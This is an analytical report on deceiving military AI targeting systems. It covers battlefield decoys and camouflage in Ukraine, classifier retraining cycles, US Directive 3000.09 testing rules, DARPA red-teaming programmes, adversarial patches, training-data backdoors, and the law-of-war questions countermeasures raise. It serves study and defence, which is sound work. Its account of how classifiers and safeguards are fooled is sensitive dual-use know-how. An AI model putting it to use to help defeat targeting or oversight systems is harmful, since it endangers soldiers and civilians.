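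In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call that claimed to come from a trench, though it was uncertain which side held it. Russian troops were listening, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker in that trench to check it, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. The episode demonstrated an effect on people. Maurin argues that deception should now also target automated sensing and classification, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", despite having a commercial interest in claiming more as a maker of decoys.

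### The retraining cycle

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life". Developers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain the classifier. Russian crews could then change the pattern, and developers would have to collect new images and retrain it again.

RFE/RL suggested that this might already be happening, because a truck with swirls appeared after the first zebra stripes, but the evidence is weak. Newdick had published pictures of both patterns by 1 June, days after the first stripes appeared, so the swirls were probably a parallel experiment rather than a response to retrained drones. Brave1 said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give details.

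The outcome depends on P, the time between new patterns, and L, the time the drones' owner needs to notice a pattern, collect and label images, retrain the model, test it and update the drones. If every truck changes pattern at once, the model is out of date for a fraction L/P of the time. If L is longer than P, each update arrives after its pattern has been replaced, so the model is always out of date.

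The next table again assumes that the software finds 90% of trucks with a familiar pattern and 40% with a new one.

| Time to update the drones | Average found, new pattern every 30 days | Average found, new pattern every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 67% | 82% |
| 2 months | 40% | 57% |
| 6 months | 40% | 40% |

Moore worried that if retraining a model to handle the tyres takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, developers spend "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". Moore proposed letting the soldiers who first notice a change label new images themselves and submit them for retraining the model. The Azov officer similarly wants every unit to have its own drone laboratory, and warned that equipment can become obsolete within three months.

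Painting a truck is cheap and quick, but Russia has to repaint each truck separately, while one software update can go to every drone. Meanwhile, the drones still recognise the trucks that crews have not yet repainted. A missile that matches its target against a stored picture may need only one new reference image, such as a recent one of the bomber with tyres on top, provided that the image suits the missile's sensor and angle of approach.

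The table also assumes that every new pattern works as well as the first, which is unlikely to remain true. A model trained on plain, striped and swirling trucks is likely to rely less on colour and more on features that the trucks share, such as the outline of the cab and the position of the wheels. Developers can also add thousands of invented patterns to simulated images before those patterns appear on Russian vehicles. Newdick notes, though, that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless variety of patterns.

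Hornets patrol roads that also carry civilian traffic, and a model retrained to accept trucks in any colour as targets may accept more civilian ones. De Cubber similarly says that a model trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses. Retraining can also reduce accuracy on familiar targets, as happened when Ukrainian researchers retrained their acoustic drone detector for a noisier season.

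The two sides also learn at different speeds. Russian crews can't easily tell whether their paint works, because a truck that survives may not have encountered a drone. Ukrainian operators can spot trucks in the drone's video that the software failed to mark. Developers can use these examples to retrain the software, and with more than 10,000 launches in three months, they could collect thousands of images quickly.

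That supply of images depends on a video link and a person watching it. Ukraine has recovered the wreckage of some Russian drones that had a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Such a drone is immune to radio jamming, but if it flies past a striped truck or dives at a mannequin, it cannot send back images of the mistake. Its developers would have to learn about new countermeasures from other drones, satellite images or the enemy's own photographs.

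## How the United States requires and tests resistance to deception

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to test weapons against an adapting enemy before any unit receives them. This testing is meant to find failures that would otherwise be repaired only after they happen, as when a drone is retrained because the enemy has painted stripes on its trucks. The directive sets no pass mark, and no test can include every countermeasure an enemy might invent.

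### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, such as homing missiles whose targets a person has chosen, but not mines or cyber weapons. AI-based systems must be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

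Two further requirements concern what happens after a countermeasure appears. Testers must confirm that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and the weapon's owner must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. A drone that recognises every known truck could still fail the first requirement if it takes six months to update. The directive sets no time limit, so officials decide what counts as rapid.

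The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called for measures that would "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 version replaced this with "sufficient confidence" and added the phrase about countermeasures. The new wording is more accurate, since no test can ensure that a weapon will work, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version also repeats an older list of possible causes of failure, including jamming, spoofing and decoys.

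The directive also does not define "realistic and practicable". A mannequin is obviously practicable, but a calculated arrangement of corner reflectors may not be, because nobody has publicly shown that one works outside simulation. If testers leave it out for that reason and an enemy then makes it work, the weapon will fail despite having met the requirement. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for those levels.

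### Who must approve a weapon

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

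| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Defends bases, crewed ships or vehicles against incoming objects, with an operator able to stop it | No |
| Defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against objects, with an operator able to stop it | No |
| Uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment | No |
| Selects and attacks targets in other ways | Yes, twice |
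| Approved earlier, but now expected to meet substantially different countermeasures | Yes, twice again |

The last row is unusual because a change in the enemy's behaviour can send an unchanged type of weapon back for review. But the directive does not specify how different a countermeasure must be to trigger a new review. Striped trucks might count as a new countermeasure or as a variety of camouflage that the first review already covered. An unexpected countermeasure also cannot trigger a review until someone notices it.

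Weapons that don't undergo a senior review must still pass the ordinary tests. Whether a weapon is classified as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how its makers and users intend it to work. It counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular group of tanks, but as autonomous if it is instructed to attack any tank of a certain model. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons are technically able to act autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Decoys can also make this distinction unclear, because a missile that switches to a decoy is attacking something no operator selected.

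The directive currently covers only weapon systems, so its testing rules might not apply to software that picks targets for a separate weapon, such as a program that finds vehicles in radar images and passes on their positions. A decoy that fools the program would still misdirect the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such targeting software should itself count as a weapon system.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The general testing rules still apply, but three officials outside the project no longer check that the tests were done. A legislative provision described by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. Outsiders otherwise learn little about the process. After the 2023 rewrite, the Pentagon declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons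 with DefenseScoop (2023).

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which would be a demanding standard if testers applied it to countermeasures. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

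The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan. Public documents don't make clear whether the department has issued it since, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can rely on.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline in a letter to the Pentagon. He warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause an incident, because American forces could lose access to bases in an allied country after an accident there. The enemy would then be using deception to make the weapon attack the wrong target rather than to protect a truck.

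A Senate committee's draft would put the testing duty into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The record could especially help users deal with countermeasures, because every other user could learn from one unit's report of a strange miss. A separate Senate bill, *S. 4697* (2026), proposes design and safety requirements.

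The offices that would do this work have been shrinking or are short of staff. The draft law would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office to reduce its staff to about 45 people. Citing a government audit, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

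### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Most researchers had been building defences against one known attack at a time, and new attacks soon defeated those defences. DARPA wanted defences that worked against whole classes of attack, and a standard way to measure how well they worked.

Its most useful products are test tools. Armory, from Two Six Technologies, runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, in scenarios that include overhead images, speech and simulated driving. It can use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM started. Shared tools let researchers test two defences against the same attack at the same strength, which is seldom possible with the published studies of radar and thermal images.

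The programme also tested physical attacks. For *APRICOT* (2020), Braunegg and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation, photographed printed adversarial patches in public places, collecting more than 1,000 images with varied distances, angles and lighting. They found it very difficult to keep a patch effective in these uncontrolled conditions. Some patches still made a detector report the false object the attacker had chosen, mostly when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Several methods flagged the patches as unusual, including some that had never been trained on patches. This is encouraging for defenders, but such methods may be less likely to flag a net or a layer of mud, which looks less unusual than a calculated patch.

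GARD ended in 2024 without producing a general guarantee that AI systems can resist deception, and DARPA passed the program's tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems instead of models. DARPA opened it to bidders in 2025, and it is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for ground vehicles and aircraft that use AI. The team's methods can include physical patches, corrupted training data and theft of the model. Only a test of the whole vehicle would reveal that a patch that works on a laboratory computer fails against a moving vehicle with two cameras, or that a vehicle with an excellent detector is still vulnerable through its radio link. DARPA's public description of SABER gives its aims and methods but no success rates. Detailed results may stay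 secret, because a list of attacks that work on American weapons would help an enemy.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre's book on military AI, describes the best-known test of this kind, which needed no calculation. The book draws on an account by Phil Root, a DARPA official. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people while Marines walked around it. On the seventh day they parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it from far away without being detected.

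All eight avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they approached, and one stripped a fir tree and walked disguised as one. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and none of the eight looked like a person walking.

The story is a good example of distribution shift caused by an adaptive opponent. The Marines did not know the model's parameters, but after six days with the engineers they knew what it had been trained on. Their methods cost almost nothing, and they found several that worked on their first day of trying.

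Scharre's account is weak evidence about detectors in general. It is second-hand and gives no detection threshold, no false alarm rate and no result for Marines who simply walked up on the same day. The sample is also small. If a detector finds each person with probability q, the chance that it misses eight independent people is (1 − q)⁸. This stays above 5% until q reaches about 31%, so a detector that found nearly a third of such people could have missed all eight by luck. The Marines in the box were together, so there were fewer than eight independent trials. The robot was also not a weapon in service. Adding boxes to its training data would probably have helped it detect the next person hidden in a box, but not one disguised as a fir tree.

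### How feasible a calculated attack is

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Li Ang Zhang and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied attacks calculated to hide objects from military AI. They judged many of them impractical because the attacker has to know too much and often has no workable way to carry them out. Ordinary methods of hiding can be cheaper, more practical and more effective. The RAND team concluded that calculated attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

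To hide a vehicle with a calculated pattern, an enemy has to:

1. Find out what sensor the weapon uses, including its wavelength and resolution, and the likely direction of approach.
2. Obtain the recognition model, or build a substitute that makes similar mistakes without access to the secret training images.
3. Calculate a change that works at many distances and angles and in different weather.
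4. Make that change to the real vehicle and keep it intact while the vehicle drives, fires and gets dirty.
5. Get past every other check, such as a second sensor, a later image or an operator.

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the attack works 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The enemy also has trouble finding out which step failed, because a vehicle that survives may never have encountered the weapon.

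Research from 2025 and 2026 has made the first three steps look easier. In simulation, Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors usually worked without knowledge of the viewing direction, and thermal clothing designed against three detectors often hid its wearers from two others. An enemy may not need a substitute model, because a computer that survives a crash might contain the weapon's software. Russian specialists have examined the wreckage of Hornet drones. The June 2026 order to adapt commercial and open-source AI could also help an enemy if a weapon's detector starts from a model that anyone can download and study.

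Other recent results support RAND's caution. Some thermal patches and clothing lost most of their effect when the detection threshold was lowered or when they faced a type of detector they were not designed to fool, and an enemy seldom knows which threshold or detector a weapon uses. Soldiers in Ukraine have mostly used paint, tyres, cloaks and mannequins, which fits the judgement that ordinary methods are more practical.

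RAND's recommendation to combine different sensors has held up less well, since both the two-pattern clothing and Russia's foam drones can deceive two kinds of sensor at once. The study also dealt with hiding, not with false targets, so it offers little reassurance about decoys. Its comparison with ordinary methods is only partly reassuring for a weapon's owner, because if paint is easier to use than an adversarial pattern, the weapon will probably encounter paint first.

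### Why a test cannot cover an unseen countermeasure

Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%. That figure holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Let u be the share of real encounters that involve a countermeasure absent from the tests, and let q be the error rate against it. The overall error rate is then at most

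(1 − u) × 1% + u × q

If u is 20%, the result can be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on q, and more trials of the old kind do not narrow that range. The value of u can also change, because an enemy who discovers a countermeasure with a high q will use it as often as possible.

Mathematical proofs have a similar limit. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter describe one way to prove that small changes cannot alter a classifier's answer. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. If at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that label, and σ is the strength of the noise, no change smaller than

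R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, R is 0.5.

On a standard collection of photographs, the method gave correct answers with this guarantee for 49% of images. A change of size 0.5 is tiny, however. Altering a 20-by-20-pixel patch by half the brightness range in all three colours is a change of about 17, although the patch covers less than 1% of the image. A stripe on a truck is therefore far outside the guarantee. Providing the guarantee also reduces accuracy and takes time. The same network classified only 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the researchers used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image.

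Proofs for other kinds of change exist, but both these proofs and adversarial training need a description of the permitted changes in advance. Nobody can write one that covers everything a soldier might put on a vehicle.

### Testing with an opponent who adapts

Testers can instead have a red team try to make the weapon fail. The team studies the weapon, tries a countermeasure, observes the result and tries again. This measures how much time, money and inside knowledge it takes to find a new countermeasure, whereas a fixed list of decoys measures performance only against known ones. The weapon is not ready if eight Marines can find a way to defeat it in an afternoon. If a well-funded team needs six months, an enemy probably will too, though a captured weapon could shorten that time.

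A test of a defence has to use an opponent who knows about the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences published at leading AI conferences and found ways around all of them. Many of the designers had tried to test against an attacker who adapts to the defence, but had not adapted the attack far enough. People who built a defence are poorly placed to break it, which is a good reason to keep the red team separate from the developer.

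This kind of testing delays the weapon. If each round of attack and repair takes six weeks, five rounds postpone fielding by about seven months, and the enemy's equipment changes in that time. Real flights and firings are expensive, so teams try most ideas in simulation first and may discard some that would have worked outdoors. A repair can also damage something else, so testers have to repeat earlier trials. The testing gives a better estimate of how much effort an enemy needs to deceive the weapon, but it does not prove that no countermeasure exists.

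### Limiting the weapon when recognition may fail

Because some countermeasures will get through any test, designers can also limit what a weapon does when it is wrong. One common limit is abstention, in which the weapon attacks only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold by showing the classifier 199 decoys, for example, and using the tenth-highest confidence score. Another decoy drawn at random from the same population then has at most a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of scoring higher. This bound does not apply to a new kind of decoy, which comes from a different population.

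Abstention helps only when a countermeasure lowers the classifier's confidence. It does not help if a good decoy or an adversarial example produces a wrong classification with high confidence, or if the target never crosses the detection threshold and so is never classified. Abstention also makes the enemy's task easier, because they only have to make a truck look odd rather than like something else.

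Commanders can also restrict where, when and against what the weapon may attack. The directive requires weapons to finish attacks within the time and area their operators intended, or to stop or ask for further instructions. Restricting a weapon to open sea leaves fewer other things for it to hit by mistake, although its ship classifier remains just as easy to fool. The weapon also can't attack targets outside the permitted area, and an enemy who works out the boundary can stay beyond it.

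Human confirmation adds a second check, by someone who makes different mistakes from the machine. A person can easily recognise a striped truck or a box with someone giggling inside, but might not recognise a mannequin that appears only eight pixels high. Confirmation also takes time, which matters most in defence. An anti-ship missile as fast as the Exocet covers about 3 km in ten seconds, so a gun crew that stopped to confirm each target could use up most of the time it had to fire. This helps explain why the directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

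The table gives a rough comparison, using illustrative values, for an area with 100 real targets and 100 decoys of an unfamiliar type. The unrestricted weapon attacks 90 of the targets and 60 of the decoys. The confidence limit reduces these numbers to 65 and 25. The area restriction excludes 30% of each. The operator approves 95% of the real targets and 30% of the decoys that the software proposes, but 20% of the approved targets escape during the delay.

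| Safeguard | Targets attacked | Decoys attacked | Share of attacks on real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Confidence limit | 65 | 25 | 72% |
| Area restriction | 63 | 42 | 60% |
| Human confirmation | 68 | 18 | 79% |
| Confidence limit and human confirmation | 49 | 8 | 87% |

Using both the confidence limit and the operator prevents most attacks on decoys, but it also prevents almost half of the attacks the weapon would have made on real targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a wrong attack would hit. A commander may accept many attacks on decoys if each one wastes only a $6,000 drone, but should accept far more missed targets if the objects that resemble targets include buses.

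Recalling a weapon in flight is a last chance to correct a mistake, but it requires a working radio link and enough time. Enemies jam such links, so the designer must also decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it continues the attack, jamming removes the safeguard when an operator might have noticed the deception. If it breaks off, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer and doesn't need to deceive the classifier. A weapon that can wait safely for the link to return partly avoids this problem, but a small drone has only minutes of battery life, and a missile cannot wait at all.

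## Law and responsibility when a countermeasure redirects a weapon

A weapon that misses its target because of a countermeasure can hit something else, including people neither side meant to attack. International humanitarian law (the law of war) has no rule specifically about deceiving machines, so lawyers have to work out from more general rules whether the weapon's owner, the deceiver or both are responsible for the harm.

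### Ruses, perfidy and the duties of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its basic rules as binding custom.

Article 37 permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war. It lists camouflage and decoys as examples, so chaff, flares, striped paint and dummy tanks are lawful in principle. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means winning the enemy's trust by falsely claiming the law's protection, with the intention of betraying that trust. For example, a soldier may not pretend to surrender and then open fire.

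Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If one side breaks these rules, the other still has to obey them.

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and adds stricter duties for attackers. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose methods that reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that would be disproportionate.

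Legal responsibility therefore depends largely on who counts as the attacker. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, but using a sticker to redirect a weapon is not violent in itself. Lawyers had the same difficulty with cyberattacks, and many now consider whether an action has violent effects.

### Why both sides can deny responsibility

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies these rules to countermeasures against AI. Two situations are fairly simple. A hacker who takes over a drone and fires it at civilians is the attacker. If soldiers lay a smokescreen and a guided bomb goes astray, the side that dropped the bomb is still the attacker.

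A pattern that fools a classifier falls between these two. The enemy using it changes the weapon's decision but does not steer the weapon, and may not know when it will fire. The weapon's owner can blame the enemy for causing the error, while the enemy can argue that the owner's weapon fired.

A deceiver who is not an attacker must still take constant care, so they must not use a countermeasure that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street. But only an attacker has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, so if both sides deny being the attacker, neither weighs the two.

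Kwik proposes to settle the matter by what the deceiver intended and could foresee, and distinguishes five strategies. A "false positive" means the weapon treats a non-target as a target, and a "false negative" means it overlooks a real target.

| Strategy | What the deceiver wants | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon attacks its owner's forces | A tank's software identifies friendly tanks as hostile | Yes |
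| Civilian false positive | The weapon attacks civilians | Software classifies handbags near a market as rifles | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon attacks false targets, whatever they are | A weapon wastes shots on tanks that do not exist | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
| False negative | The weapon overlooks the deceiver's forces | A fabric pattern hides soldiers | Usually not |
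| Random drop | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Smoke blinds a guided bomb | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |

Some lawyers would also count causing a false negative as an attack if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity. This would make little practical difference, because hiding a soldier from a weapon adds little risk to civilians.

Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Suppose an enemy corrupts a weapon's training data so that it fires more readily, but the owner will not use the weapon until next month. The enemy can't know where the owner will use it or who will be nearby, so Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect the enemy to calculate civilian harm. A backdoor, a hidden flaw that the enemy can trigger at a chosen moment, gives the enemy much more control, so it is more likely to count as an attack.

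### The turtle figurines

*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Lieber Institute, 2024) uses a hypothetical massacre as its main example. A state called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. The guns then kill dozens of people on their way home from the market. All the victims were carrying turtle figurines that a vendor had handed out. After weeks of investigation, Alpha discovers that its enemy, Beta, had printed the turtles with a pattern that made the guns' software classify them as rifles.

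Beta gave the turtles to civilians to get those civilians killed, which makes this a civilian false positive. Under Kwik's framework, handing out the turtles was itself an attack carried out through Alpha's guns, even though Beta fired no shots and never controlled the guns. Beta violated the ban on attacking civilians, and those responsible might be guilty of a war crime.

Beta also had a military motive. Public outrage forced Alpha to withdraw all its sentry guns, so Beta had defeated an expensive weapon with a 3D printer and a capable technical team.

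Kwik writes that such an incident could happen today. The printed turtle in the earlier experiment fooled a classifier from many angles, but a weapon's camera would be harder to fool. With 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view (illustrative values), a figurine 10 centimetres wide spans about 4 pixels at 50 metres, too few to show a detailed pattern. Beta would also need a good substitute for the guns' secret software. The legal argument applies equally to a larger object and a simpler deception.

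### A decoy that diverts a missile

Most countermeasures have no such purpose. Suppose a warship fires chaff at an incoming missile, which flies through the cloud, locks on to a passenger ferry and hits it. (Chaff probably diverted the missiles that hit the *Atlantic Conveyor* in 1982 in the same way, but that ship was carrying military cargo.) The crew wanted the missile to miss and did not care where it went, so the chaff is either an agnostic false positive or a random drop, and the same test applies to both.

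If the crew had no sign of a ferry nearby, they could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. The side that fired the missile remains the attacker and has to explain what it did to check for civilian ships in the area where the seeker would search.

Now suppose the ferry was clearly visible on the warship's radar, just behind where the chaff would bloom. If the crew could foresee that the missile might hit it, Kwik's framework makes firing the chaff an attack. The crew must then weigh the danger to the passengers against the advantage of saving the warship.

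Other lawyers would leave that duty with the side that fired the missile. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 set of rules by legal experts, makes a hacker responsible for deliberately directing a weapon at chosen targets or at civilians. A hacker who merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate may violate the duty of constant care, but does not become the attacker. William Boothby, another specialist in weapons law, compares such a countermeasure to a parry in fencing, which turns a blow aside without taking over the sword to use it against someone else.

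The choice between these views could change what the crew may do. Suppose the chaff cuts the chance that the missile hits the warship from 70% to 10%, and a hit would kill 20 sailors. Firing it saves 12 lives on average. If it also creates a 5% chance of a hit on the ferry that would kill 30 passengers, the expected loss is 1.5 lives, and at a 50% chance it is 15. The law does not reduce proportionality to this arithmetic, and the military advantage includes the survival of the ship as well as its crew. Kwik's rule would still require the crew to consider the difference, but it leaves open how likely the harm must be before it counts as foreseeable.

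Kwik moves responsibility to the deceiver on the grounds that the owner often cannot notice a calculated pattern before it works. This is convincing for turtles but much less so for chaff, which anyone who fires an anti-ship missile should expect. A crew firing chaff has only seconds to respond, so the duty to protect ferries would have to be met mainly in advance, for instance through standing orders about where to fire chaff near civilian shipping.

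The same reasoning applies to the mannequins Russia has set up beside roads. A dummy that attracts a drone in an empty field endangers almost nobody, but whoever places one beside a road with civilian traffic can foresee that a drone diving at it may kill a passing driver.

### Can anyone commit perfidy against a machine?

Suppose soldiers wear sunglasses with a pattern that makes an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. The tank does not fire, and the soldiers walk up and destroy it. If they had worn real Red Cross emblems to deceive a human crew and then killed the crew, this would plainly have been perfidy.

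Kwik describes two ways to read Article 37. Under the first, deceiving the tank's software amounts to deceiving its owner if the software carries out the owner's will. Kwik prefers the second, under which perfidy requires a human victim, because a machine only follows its programming and has no trust to betray. The case for perfidy is stronger if the pattern also makes a human operator cancel a strike.

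The second reading fits the wording better, but it undermines one purpose of the ban on perfidy, which is to let soldiers safely spare people who appear to be protected. If enemies could freely imitate the "Red Cross" label, an owner might program its weapons to ignore that label, and real medical staff would then be in more danger.

A further difficulty is that an autonomous tank has no crew. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, but the soldiers destroyed only a machine. Even on the first reading, they might not have broken that article, although they would have if the tank had been protecting troops whom they then shot.

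The soldiers may also not know why the tank didn't attack them. They can see that the pattern works, but not whether the tank's software labelled them "Red Cross", "civilian" or "tree". Kwik suggests that intent to abuse the law is easier to prove when a deceiver aims for a protected label than when the deceiver would accept any harmless one.

Perfidy depends on intent, so it seems right that an enemy who did not know what false label a weapon would assign can be excused, but ignorance should not always be an excuse. An enemy who corrupts the training data chooses the false label. One who develops a deceptive pattern on a substitute model can see the label that model gives, and would have good reason to expect the same from the real weapon. Records from the developers' computers could therefore be better evidence of intent than anything the soldiers knew.

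Attackers may also refrain from striking when too many civilians are nearby, so an enemy could protect a military building by making the software detect dozens of imaginary people on its roof. The law forbids using civilians as shields. Kwik is initially inclined to think this ban doesn't cover imaginary ones, because the trick puts nobody in danger, but accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

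### What the weapon's owner still has to do

In Kwik's account, even when the deceiver is responsible, the owner must still monitor its weapons, make them resistant to countermeasures and intervene if they begin to endanger civilians. These duties cover only countermeasures the owner could foresee and identify. An owner who carelessly trained a model on data from an unknown source is more clearly at fault than one who took reasonable precautions but whose enemy secretly planted a backdoor.

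Experience changes what a party can foresee. On the first Friday, Alpha might fairly say that it had no warning about the turtles. If it had left the guns switched on for the next market day without knowing why they had fired, it could hardly have said so again, because it would have known that the guns had become unreliable even without understanding the pattern.

Alpha's position on the first Friday is also open to question, because researchers had published the turtle experiment years earlier. An owner who knows that such patterns exist has a reason to test the weapon against deception, which US policy requires, and to limit where it can fire. An owner who did neither would have a weak defence, even if nobody could have predicted which pattern the enemy would use.

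Kwik thinks commanders may rely on such tests unless events in the field suggest that someone has tampered with the weapon or is deceiving it. Reports of a new decoy should therefore reach commanders as well as the engineers who retrain the software.

### Human control and human error

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, draw a broader conclusion. They argue that the possibility of deception strengthens the case for meaningful human control, the principle that people must retain a real say over the use of force. In the experiment behind their title, small changes to pictures of school buses made a classifier label them ostriches. A person would never make that mistake, so a human operator could act as a "fail-safe". (A weapon that took a bus for an ostrich would presumably leave it alone. The turtle that looks like a rifle is the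 more dangerous error.)

Their argument applies even to a weapon that usually recognises targets better than a soldier, because it could still make a disastrous mistake if someone exploited a flaw in its training. They also point out that a weapon that is predictable in tests can abruptly become unpredictable when an enemy attacks its software. A ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC recommends, would therefore have to take deliberate deception into account.

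Enemies can deceive human operators too. A distant mannequin can fool them, and chaff probably fooled British missile crews in the Falklands. Human control is a strong safeguard against a pattern that affects only software, but a weak one against a decoy that also fools people.

An operator's ability to prevent a wrong attack also depends on what the operator can see, because a person who merely approves the machine's answers adds little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a countermeasure makes the software propose a civilian vehicle as a target in 60% of encounters. If the operator examines the camera image and rejects 90% of these proposals, 6% of encounters end in a wrong attack. If the operator sees only the label "military truck" and rejects 10%, 54% do.

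Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that enemies can attack software that only advises people. Even an explanation from the software may not help. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck, and the classifier still labelled it "truck", but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator who checked that explanation might have rejected a correct answer.

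Responsibility is also harder to assign when a countermeasure causes a system to give its operator bad advice, because the operator then decides whether to act on it. Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice, and whether the deceiver could foresee that the operator would do so. The operator's presence would at least make the ban on perfidy easier to apply, since there would be a human to deceive.

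Amoroso and colleagues exempt purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as Phalanx, from their objections to autonomous weapons because these systems react faster than people can. But a deceived defensive gun can also hit the wrong thing, so this exemption depends on there being few civilian objects within the gun's range.

They also support a proposal for weapons to keep secure records of each engagement, so that inspectors could check that a person was in control. Such records could also help settle cases like that of the turtles. If the guns had stored their camera footage and the software's labels for it, Alpha might have found the cause in hours instead of weeks.

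### What the UN talks have settled

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 containing elements for a possible international agreement, including a description of the weapons the agreement would cover. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the report a breakthrough but thinks the description leaves important questions open.

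Earlier drafts required a weapon's parts to be "functionally integrated". The September text refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", which could include a changing network of sensors and computers. On this reading, separate targeting software might be part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review whether its use would be lawful. They could use that review to ask how easily a decoy can fool the software. Sari notes that it is unclear whether the group intended such a broad result.

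The December 2025 draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons does not mention deception. It has no rule for a person who deceives someone else's weapon, so it does not address the dispute between Kwik and Boothby. The word "countermeasures" appears once, in a rule that lets states keep a few otherwise forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In 2019 the group had at least agreed that states developing autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing".

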